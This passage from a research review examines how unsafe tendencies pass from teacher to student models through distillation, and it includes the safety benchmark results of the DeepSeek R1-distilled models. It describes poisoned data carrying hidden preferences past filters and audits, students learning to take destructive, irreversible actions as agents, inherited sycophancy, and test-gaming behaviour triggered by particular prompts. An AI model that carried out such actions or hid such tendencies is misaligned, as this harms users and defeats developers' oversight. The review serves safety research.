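As an alternative, the researchers had an untrained copy of each student model paraphrase all the teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. When Granite rewrote the answers, the gap was 26.5 points for the Qwen2.5 student and 7.3 for the Granite student. When Ministral rewrote them, the gaps were 17.3 and 14.7 points, respectively.

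One reason for this persistence is that paraphrasing kept much of the signal. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the words from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

A developer who uses a cheap model to clean up training data by rewriting it can also pass that model's tendencies to the student. Ministral was the least careful of the three models before distillation. When the Qwen2.5 student learned from Ministral's paraphrases of the harm-accepting teacher's answers, it avoided harm in only about 8% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% when it learned from the original answers.

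A developer could instead leave the sensitive words out of training. Madl (2026) tested this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, using teachers that preferred a particular company. Madl removed the company's name from the loss, but the student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. The preference had passed through words that the model represents similarly to the name. In this case, scanning the finished student for unusually likely words could detect the problem, and a small edit to the output layer could remove it.

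The scan would miss some kinds of tendencies. Madl also trained students on the outputs of a sycophantic teacher, leaving words that signal agreement or correction out of the loss. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and none of four audits detected it.

Madl also tried to predict transfer before training by comparing the direction of the student's first training step with the direction of the teacher's earlier change. This predicted transfer very well in small digit-reading networks, where the theorem on subliminal learning applies, but not reliably in language models, so an audit that works for one kind of signal can give false assurance about another.

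### Safety training after distillation

Tang and Yen also tested whether later safety training could repair the students. They took students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen teachers and gave each student one of three kinds of training. Supervised training used 5,000 safety answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. General preference training used pairs of answers to the same prompts and taught the student to favour the safer answer. Targeted preference training used 5,000 pairs of decisions written to resemble those in ManagerBench. The table shows how often the students avoided harm, in per cent.

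| Student | Later training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| | Supervised | 3.1 | 3.5 | -0.4 |
| | General preferences | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| | Targeted preferences | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| | Supervised | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| | General preferences | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
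| | Targeted preferences | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |

Supervised training nearly erased the difference, but only by making all the students less safe. They also complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and lost 13 to 27 points on science questions. These broad losses suggest that the data or the settings were unsuitable. The learning rate, for example, was 20 times that of preference training. Other researchers have made students safer with supervised training on refusals, so this result doesn't show that the method always fails.

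General preference training removed about 12% of the difference between the Qwen2.5 students and 58% of the difference between the Granite students. Tang and Yen emphasize that a difference remained, but the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up avoiding harm 65.5% of the time, more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's student had without later training. It also pursued its goal less often when only property was at risk, in 75% of those scenarios instead of 93%.

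The Qwen2.5 result is more worrying for a developer who tests only refusals. After general preference training, the student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4.0% of HarmBench requests, down from 20.5%. It would look repaired on that test, but it still failed to avoid harm in six of ten ManagerBench scenarios.

Replacing some of the bad teacher's answers before training worked better for this student. With half the training answers from the original teacher, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 47.4% of the time, about as often as its control. Granite needed three-quarters of its training answers from the original teacher to match its control. A developer would need a trusted teacher to do this, and would then have little reason to use the bad one.

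### An agent that learned to delete things

A teacher model's attitude may matter more when the student model can act. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks for which the right response was to delete something, such as an account that posts spam.

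This teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool. In each of three repetitions, between 64 and 245 plans remained, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model, the student, on them. They then tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could choose between destructive and reversible tools.

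The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from distillation itself, because the teacher wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style will more often start with something destructive. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The 28.6-point difference between the two students is a better estimate of the effect of the first teacher's deletion habit.

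The results varied enormously between training runs, and transfer to other models was weaker. The rates of destructive first actions, in per cent, were:

| Teacher | Student | Student before distillation | Three training runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 | 25.5 |
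| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 16.0, 2.2, 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 22.6, 5.2, 20.2 | 16.0 |

The Llama student was nearly nine times as destructive as the format-matched control in the first run, but only slightly more destructive in the second. A developer who trained and tested one student could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the next. Each run used a new teacher and a different amount of surviving data, so the variation reflects more than chance in training the student.

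The average rate rose in every pairing, including the one across model families. But the Qwen student's average rose by only 9.3 points, and in one run the student became less destructive. The researchers ran the format-matched control only for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, where copying the plans' style explained 5.7 points. Copying style could also explain much of the Qwen student's increase.

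The effect also appeared in larger models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Qwen model, the student's rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

In a second test, the agents could look up information before acting, and their tool calls took effect in a simulated system. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the format-matched control. The smaller Llama student, trained by the 8-billion-parameter teacher, did so in 40.9% of episodes, up from 25.0% before distillation. Transfer to a smaller model can therefore have practical consequences, although this comparison also lacks a format-matched control.

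The student models usually followed explicit prohibitions. When the prompt said not to destroy anything, nearly all of them destroyed something in at most 3% of trials. Their default choice had changed, so the risk is greatest when the instructions leave the choice to the model.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to take destructive actions only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour. This matches other experiments in which a backdoor did not transfer when the trigger was missing from the data, but it is not a strong test because the teacher had learned the behaviour fairly weakly.

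### How a filter can leave a signal

Dang and colleagues had a language model look for any hint of destruction or disposal in the plans that survived the filter. It flagged all five destructive examples that the researchers had prepared as a test, but it removed only one of the 1,200 plans it checked. The students' average rate afterwards was 41.8%, slightly higher than before.

Simple imitation does not explain the result either. The deletion-trained teacher's plans that survived filtering used less consequential actions than the format-matched control teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choice of tools should have become more cautious.

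One possible explanation is that the filter's selection of plans contains information about the teacher, even if each surviving plan is harmless. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the deletion-trained teacher's plans, but at most 3 of the 400 plans from either control teacher. It also removed some tasks entirely, leaving 22 to 52 of the original 60 prompts.

Someone who checks training examples one at a time cannot see a pattern in which examples are absent. Similarly, if an editor deletes every sentence that mentions rain from a travel diary, no single remaining sentence reveals the deletions, but a reader who knows how long the trip lasted may notice that several days are missing.

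The evidence that students learned from this pattern is weak. Students tended to be more destructive when less of the data passed the filter, but this could be chance, or it could be because a stronger deletion habit in the teacher would both trigger the filter more often and transfer more strongly. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still transferred, so the transfer does not require heavy filtering. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

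### Data that someone has poisoned

A developer may also train on data that somebody has deliberately altered. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teachers with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, answer general instructions. They removed visible references to the subject and trained students from several model families on the remaining data. The students often acquired the preference even when the teacher belonged to another family. For instance, after training on answers from a Gemma model, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of tests and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, while students of a teacher without the preference never did.

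None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably prevented this. One defence used a language model that was given the method and the target, but it flagged less than 6% of the examples. The same kinds of check caught every example in several older attacks, including one with a conspicuous trigger word.

Paraphrasing every answer with another model had very uneven effects. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan 78% of the time after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data as a control, 68% after the informed filter and 24% after paraphrasing. For the United Kingdom, the corresponding rates were 36%, 32% and 52%. The researchers describe the reductions as marginal, which understates the drop for Reagan after paraphrasing, but a developer could not know in advance whether paraphrasing would help.

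These preferences transferred between model families much more readily than preferences hidden in lists of numbers. Ordinary answers probably contain patterns of wording that many models associate with the same subject. Answers to open-ended questions also transferred the preference more strongly, just as broad prompts led to stronger transfer than mathematics prompts in Askin and colleagues' comparison. However, the experiments did not test refusals, and most of the training sets consisted entirely of poisoned answers.

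Mixing in clean data is often a safe precaution. Tang and Yen's result supports this, as does an earlier experiment on subliminal learning, cited by Clarke and colleagues, in which transfer almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a normal teacher. But Clarke and colleagues' own experiments show when the opposite can happen.

The researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, using prompts that all mentioned a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists from the normal model, with other names or none, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. The effect disappeared when the data contained no names.

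Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first 5,000 examples, the name and the task of continuing lists always appear together, so training can't separate them and links German mainly to the task. An ordinary chat doesn't involve that task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They estimate the fraction of the teacher's trait that appears in response to the name as

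$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name.

With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

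$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03.$$

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding the same amount of unrelated data leaves $L$ at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions also produced no German answers. The formula doesn't explain why a Gemma student learned the trait from a very large number of poisoned lists alone.

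A similar effect appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, under a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. Developers sometimes use such prompts so that the model won't behave badly without them. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the student's answers under that prompt were misaligned. When similar clean examples under a normal prompt made up four-fifths of the data, the rate under the test-gaming prompt was 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed near its original level.

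This could matter for a developer who combines several specialized teachers. If a medical teacher has a fault and the teachers for other subjects do not, the student could learn from their clean answers to show the fault only on medical questions. Tests on other subjects would then miss it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing formatting that identifies which model wrote each answer, but they have not tested this, and it wouldn't hide the subject of a question.

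*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

### What filtering can promise

Filtering can keep a student from directly imitating content that the filter recognizes. This is worth doing because much of what students inherit is visible in the teacher's answers, including careless advice, planted advertisements and compliance with harmful requests. Filtering for correct answers can also improve a student's abilities, as it did for Tang and Yen's students. But correctness is different from safety, since a teacher with poor judgment about risk can still solve a physics problem.

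Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will be safe. Most filters check one example at a time, but an unsafe tendency may depend on small regularities across thousands of examples, on the other data in the training set, or on which examples the filter removed. A stricter filter of the same kind doesn't solve this, because although it may remove more of the visibly faulty examples, it also changes which examples remain.

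Predicting the effect of a whole dataset is a possible alternative. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's likely misalignment from its training data before training begins. Editing real training data according to these estimates often improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether its behaviour improved.

For now, a developer has to test the trained student. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks and recording which teacher supplied the data. But testing has limits. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their students directly, a language model flagged a problem in every student with a simple hidden preference, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did substantially worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

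The tests also have to match the tendency a developer is worried about. Refusal benchmarks would have missed the careless judgment in Tang and Yen's students, and the deletion habit in Dang and colleagues' students rarely appeared when a prompt forbade destruction. A developer also needs to retest any student after retraining it, even on the same filtered data.

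## Comparisons of released small models

Most people encounter distillation through models that companies release for download. The best studied are six that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled in early 2025 from R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Researchers have compared these six with R1, the models DeepSeek started from, and small models from other companies. These comparisons cover models trained at full commercial scale, but the researchers could not control how the companies trained them.

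### How DeepSeek made its distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained each student on the same 804,745 samples, going through them two or three times. About 49% were mathematics, 26% code, 3% science and logic, and 22% general tasks such as creative writing, factual questions and role-playing. The paper lists no safety category, but some of the general samples may contain refusals because DeepSeek took part of them from the training data of its chat model, DeepSeek-V3.

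The students received only this supervised training, so the method is sequence distillation. DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning to show how much distillation could achieve alone.

According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek generated the students' reasoning samples with a checkpoint from R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and kept only correct answers. R1 had its main safety training afterwards, in a second stage, where a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples scored its answers for safety. The students therefore had little chance to copy what R1 later learned about refusing.

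Five of the six students also started from plain pretrained models. The largest started from an Instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students and R1 on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The table gives the percentage of responses, including their reasoning, that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

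| Model | Starting model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6 | 50.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.2 | 45.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.5 | 42.8 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.7 | 32.8 |
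| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.3 | 37.2 |

Every student was far less safe than R1 on direct requests. The gap was much smaller on jailbreaks, where the 70-billion-parameter student did about as well as R1.

R1 itself was not very safe. In DeepSeek's own tests, 25.2% of its responses to risky questions were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to the questions, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. A filter that DeepSeek runs on its service cut R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, but people who download a distilled model don't get that filter.

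### Before and after distillation

The 70-billion-parameter student is the only one that researchers can compare with a safety-trained starting point. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested it alongside Llama-3.3-70B and R1. The percentages of unsafe outcomes, judged mainly on the final answers, were:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled Llama 70B | R1 |
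|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AIR-Bench) | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Planted instructions | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation made the model less safe in all their tests, but jailbreaks succeeded less often against the student. Failures increased only slightly in the cyberattack test, by about 18 of 377 prompts, and in the phishing test, where the starting model already failed almost every time. Safety declined most clearly in the code interpreter test, where the unsafe rate nearly doubled, and in the test with instructions planted in the input to override the developer's.

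In those two tests and on jailbreaks, the student ended up close to R1, whether that made it less safe or safer. Inheritance would produce this pattern, but so would long reasoning if it makes any model better at noticing some jailbreaks and more inclined to follow planted instructions. On AIR-Bench, the student was less safe than both its starting model and R1. Imitation of the finished R1 can't explain that result, but ordinary erosion or imitation of the earlier checkpoint could.

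Jiang and colleagues also compared this student with two other models, using GPT-4o to judge which of two responses was safer. The student's response was judged safer than that of the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B in 76.6% of comparisons. Against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student won 32.3% of comparisons and lost 45.7%. The student seems to have kept a good part of the safety training it started with.

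Results differed on a Chinese test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with Instruct models and concluded that distillation had harmed safety. On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four students scored lower than the Instruct models and two scored higher, with the biggest losses on questions about discrimination. But when the models had to respond to risky questions, the students on average gave fewer harmful answers than the Instruct models (3.1% versus 5.6%) and refused about as often (59.4% versus 60.7%).

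DeepSeek started five of the students from the pretrained versions, not the Instruct versions, so these results don't compare those models before and after distillation. The only valid comparison is for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and its harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, but its score for recognizing risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese text in DeepSeek's samples helped the smaller Llama student, and the same could be true of the larger one. A model that reads Chinese better may handle Chinese requests more safely without being any safer in English.

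### A ranking of 32 models

In the widest comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Huawei tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The three most vulnerable were the R1-distilled models, Mistral-v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The researchers report that the R1-distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they started from.

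Two of their scoring choices affect this result. First, they count a response as safe only if both its reasoning and its final answer are safe. This is reasonable for models that show their reasoning to the user, because harmful instructions are just as usable there. But it gives reasoning models two ways to fail, while an Instruct model that answers directly has only one.

Counting unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers can greatly raise a model's measured unsafe rate. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and answers in the R1 family's responses to StrongREJECT separately. They found that 36.5% of responses had an unsafe answer and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, so counting both raises the unsafe rate to 58.9%. The classifier that Li and colleagues used also sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

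The second choice is to score each model by its worst result. The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks, first with the original prompts and then with misleading text added either to the end of the prompt or to the start of the model's response. If $A_{d,k}$ is a model's attack success rate on benchmark $d$ under condition $k$, its overall score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} \max_k A_{d,k}.$$

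For most models, the worst result came from adding text at the start of the response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, so the score reflects a real risk. But it is a poor measure of how the model responds to an ordinary user, and it can hide differences between models.

DeepSeek made one of the distilled models by training the pretrained base version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning from a later version of R1. On SORRY-Bench, with misleading text in the prompt, Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses 16.1% of the time and DeepSeek's distilled model 9.0%. With misleading text at the start of the response, the rates were 36.5% and 37.3%. Taking each model's maximum rate discards the first pair of results, where DeepSeek's model was safer.

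Li and colleagues compare the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3 as the student's starting model. With misleading text in the prompt, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% for Llama-3.1 and 58.6% for the student. A gap that large probably doesn't come from the difference between the two Llama versions, but the exact increase is uncertain.

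Several other students started from pretrained models. A pretrained model may respond to a harmful request with irrelevant text, which counts as safe, so a student can score worse on safety than the model it started from partly because it has learned to answer.

Even with these reservations, the R1-distilled models are weak on safety. Zhou and colleagues found clear losses even though they mostly judged only the final answers. The ranking is less reliable as a measure of how much safety was lost through distillation.

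### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Gemma 3's results suggest that distillation alone does not make a model unsafe. Mansurov and colleagues list Gemma 3 among the projects that used distillation, yet Gemma-3-27B was one of the five safest models in the Huawei ranking. One role-play jailbreak still worked on it every time. Li and colleagues tested only the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, so their results don't show whether the smallest Gemma 3 models are equally safe.

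Qwen3-8B is a closer match for DeepSeek's students. Alibaba distilled it from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using both text from the teacher and on-policy distillation (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). It had no reinforcement learning of its own. Yet in Lee and colleagues' tests of ThinkSafe, before any added safety training, it complied with harmful requests half as often as the R1-distilled Llama of the same size.

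Both are distilled reasoning models, so something besides distillation must explain much of the difference between them. The main candidates are the starting model, the lack of a safety stage, the style of reasoning and, across the wider set of models, model size.

### The starting model and the missing safety stage

Starting from a safety-trained model may make a student safer, but later training can evidently remove most of the benefit. Among the R1-distilled models in the table, the only student that began with safety training was also the safest. *SafeChain* also tested two reasoning models, QwQ and Sky-T1, that both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On StrongREJECT, QwQ gave unsafe responses to 2.9% of requests and Sky-T1 to 48.6%. Sky-T1 was therefore about as unsafe as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student (49.5%), which started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B.

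That makes the later training a more likely explanation. DeepSeek's students had no documented safety stage, and most of their data came from a checkpoint that had not yet had R1's main safety training. Qwen3-8B also skipped reinforcement learning, but its teacher had completed all its training, including a general reinforcement learning stage. A student may therefore not need its own safety stage if its teacher has already had one. Alibaba's choice of prompts and its use of on-policy distillation could also explain the difference.

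Fine-tuning R1-distilled models on safe answers from R1 may not be enough to make them safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried this, and the models still gave harmful answers. The paper identified five risky patterns in the reasoning, including paying no attention to safety. Removing every example with any of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data.

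Better safety data can make these students safer, as the 1,000 examples in STAR-1 did for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama. A missing safety stage is therefore the most useful explanation for a developer, who can add one. This improvement does not prove that the omission caused the problem, because safety training would probably also repair a student that had become unsafe for another reason.

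### Reasoning style

Reasoning might make a model less safe. A reasoning model may explore how to carry out a harmful request before deciding whether to refuse, and that can lead it to answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the R1 models and found that, of the settings they tried, the models were safest when forced to skip their reasoning. However, forcing them to reason for longer also helped, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe.

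Li and colleagues' results on models that can switch reasoning on and off are mixed. On SORRY-Bench with no misleading text added, the percentages of unsafe responses were:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |

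On average, reasoning raised the unsafe rate from 9.3% to 16.3% for the whole response, but only to 10.8% for the final answer. Most of the increase therefore came from unsafe content in the reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's final answers became less safe, while GLM-4.5-Air's became safer.

The three safest models in the ranking were also reasoning models. GPT-OSS, for example, learned to reason about its safety rules through deliberative alignment. The subjects a model learned to reason about seem to affect its safety more than whether it reasons. DeepSeek's students learned mostly from mathematics and code, where the right response is always to work out the answer.

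### Size

Among the six R1-distilled models, the larger students were generally safer, but the models differ in more than size. The two smallest started from math models, the largest started from an Instruct model, and DeepSeek trained the smallest at five times the learning rate of the largest.

Size comparisons are fairer between models with similar starting models. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had an unsafe rate 17 points lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on StrongREJECT, but less than one point lower on WildJailbreak. The 32-billion-parameter student's rate was 8 points lower than the 14-billion-parameter student's on StrongREJECT and 2 points lower on WildJailbreak. In these models, greater size may help with plain harmful requests but does little against jailbreaks.

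Li and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on safety across their 32 models. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled models were less safe. The Gemma, GPT-OSS and Llama trends are each based on only two models. The R1-distilled trend seems to contradict the *SafeChain* results. The worst-case scoring may explain the difference, and Li and colleagues also left out the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the least safe in the *SafeChain* tests.

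*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also found no clear relationship between a model's size and its attack success rate. The correlation was -0.21 for direct harmful requests and 0.09 for jailbreaks written by people, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Models trained on more text tended to have lower attack success rates, with correlations of -0.49 and -0.52. That may be because newer models tend to train on more text and also get more safety training.

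A model's score on a general-knowledge test was the best predictor of whether it would comply with direct harmful requests (-0.71), but a much weaker predictor for jailbreaks (-0.33). Small models are therefore not necessarily unsafe, although the least capable ones seem more likely to comply with a direct harmful request.

### Where reasoning models refuse

A model that answers directly has to begin any refusal in its first few words, but whether a reasoning model refuses could be determined at any point before its final answer. To find out when this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampling five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Whether a model refused varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the outcome was not fully determined before the reasoning began.

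The researchers then selected prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the R1-distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually.

For one prompt about identity theft, the researchers varied the opening words of the distilled Llama's reasoning. The model refused in all 15 attempts when the opening described someone asking how to commit the crime, but nearly always complied when it was "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit it. The same openings had similar effects on the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which suggests that both students learned the pattern from their shared teacher.

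DeepSeek's training data offers a possible reason. The company wanted R1 to reason in the first person, and a sample mathematics solution in its paper begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". After training on hundreds of thousands of such examples, a student model may follow this kind of opening with a full solution, whatever the subject. But the openings differ in meaning, since only one presents the request as somebody else's. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them only on models trained on R1's outputs, so other models might react the same way.

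The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is not good evidence about distillation either, because that model has a different architecture and had both reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. The detailed comparison also covers only 32 prompts per model, all chosen because the reasoning strongly affected the outcome.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including R1-distilled ones, this estimate stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the final answer. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

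The classifier may partly detect a harmful subject instead of a decision to refuse. This could explain why the model's activations still point to a refusal much later, even if the model decides in its first sentence whether to answer. The classifier's examples of refusals were responses to harmful requests, while its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it could tell them apart by subject alone. A model could then recognize throughout its reasoning that a request is harmful and still go on to answer it.

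The late drop appears to affect behaviour. Yin and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) pushed the estimate down. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. The R1-distilled models therefore seem to have kept, or acquired, some ability to recognize harmful requests without reliably acting on it. That would help explain why a small amount of safety training can repair them.

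### What a control student would add

None of these comparisons has a control student, so the R1-distilled models' results have two possible explanations. In Zhou and colleagues' code interpreter test, for example, the unsafe rate rose from 29.6% in the starting model to 56.8% in the student. The student may have learned an unsafe tendency from R1's text. Or fine-tuning on 800,000 samples of mathematics, code and general tasks might have weakened its refusals regardless of the samples' source, as fine-tuning without a teacher did in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment.

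Training a second Llama-3.3-70B on the same prompts, but with answers from a safer reasoning model, would help distinguish these explanations. If its rate also rose to around 55%, R1's faults would have contributed little. If it stayed near 30%, R1's faults would probably explain most of the increase. Without the second model's rate, nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for the released models.

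To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took the pretrained model behind its 32-billion-parameter student and trained it to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The paper compares the two models on mathematics, science and code but not on safety. If the model trained without a teacher were just as unsafe as the student, learning to reason without safety training would be a more likely cause than anything in R1's text.

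Gemma 3's good results have the same limitation. They show that a company can use distillation and still release a comparatively safe model, but not how distillation affected the model's safety. Distillation may have reduced safety and Google's other training restored it, or the model may have learned safe behavior from its teacher. Finding out would require comparing Gemma 3 with a version that Google had trained in the same way but without a teacher.

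## Open models built from the outputs of frontier models

DeepSeek distilled its small models from R1, a large teacher model it had trained itself. US companies and officials allege that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also train their large models on the outputs of closed American models such as Claude and GPT, and that this copying doesn't carry over the originals' safeguards. If so, a small model distilled from one of these large ones would be two steps removed from the original's safety training. The evidence of copying is fairly detailed, but there is much less evidence about whether the safeguards are lost, and most of it doesn't come from tests of distillation.

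### What companies and officials documented

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek more than 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies mainly through IP addresses and other data attached to the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

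The companies mostly wanted help with reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and such grades can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then said more cautiously that they are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build. It reported no safety tests of the three companies' models.

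In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported further large-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences Anthropic introduced, including one that stops users from editing the conversation history. These defences make Claude harder to copy but provide no information about how safe the copies are.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April 2026, that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. This is a claim about what distillation makes possible, not a test result. Defense One (2026) reported that the memorandum named no companies.

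In an advisory of 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three that Anthropic had named. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists many of the models allegedly used as teachers. For example, the agencies allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

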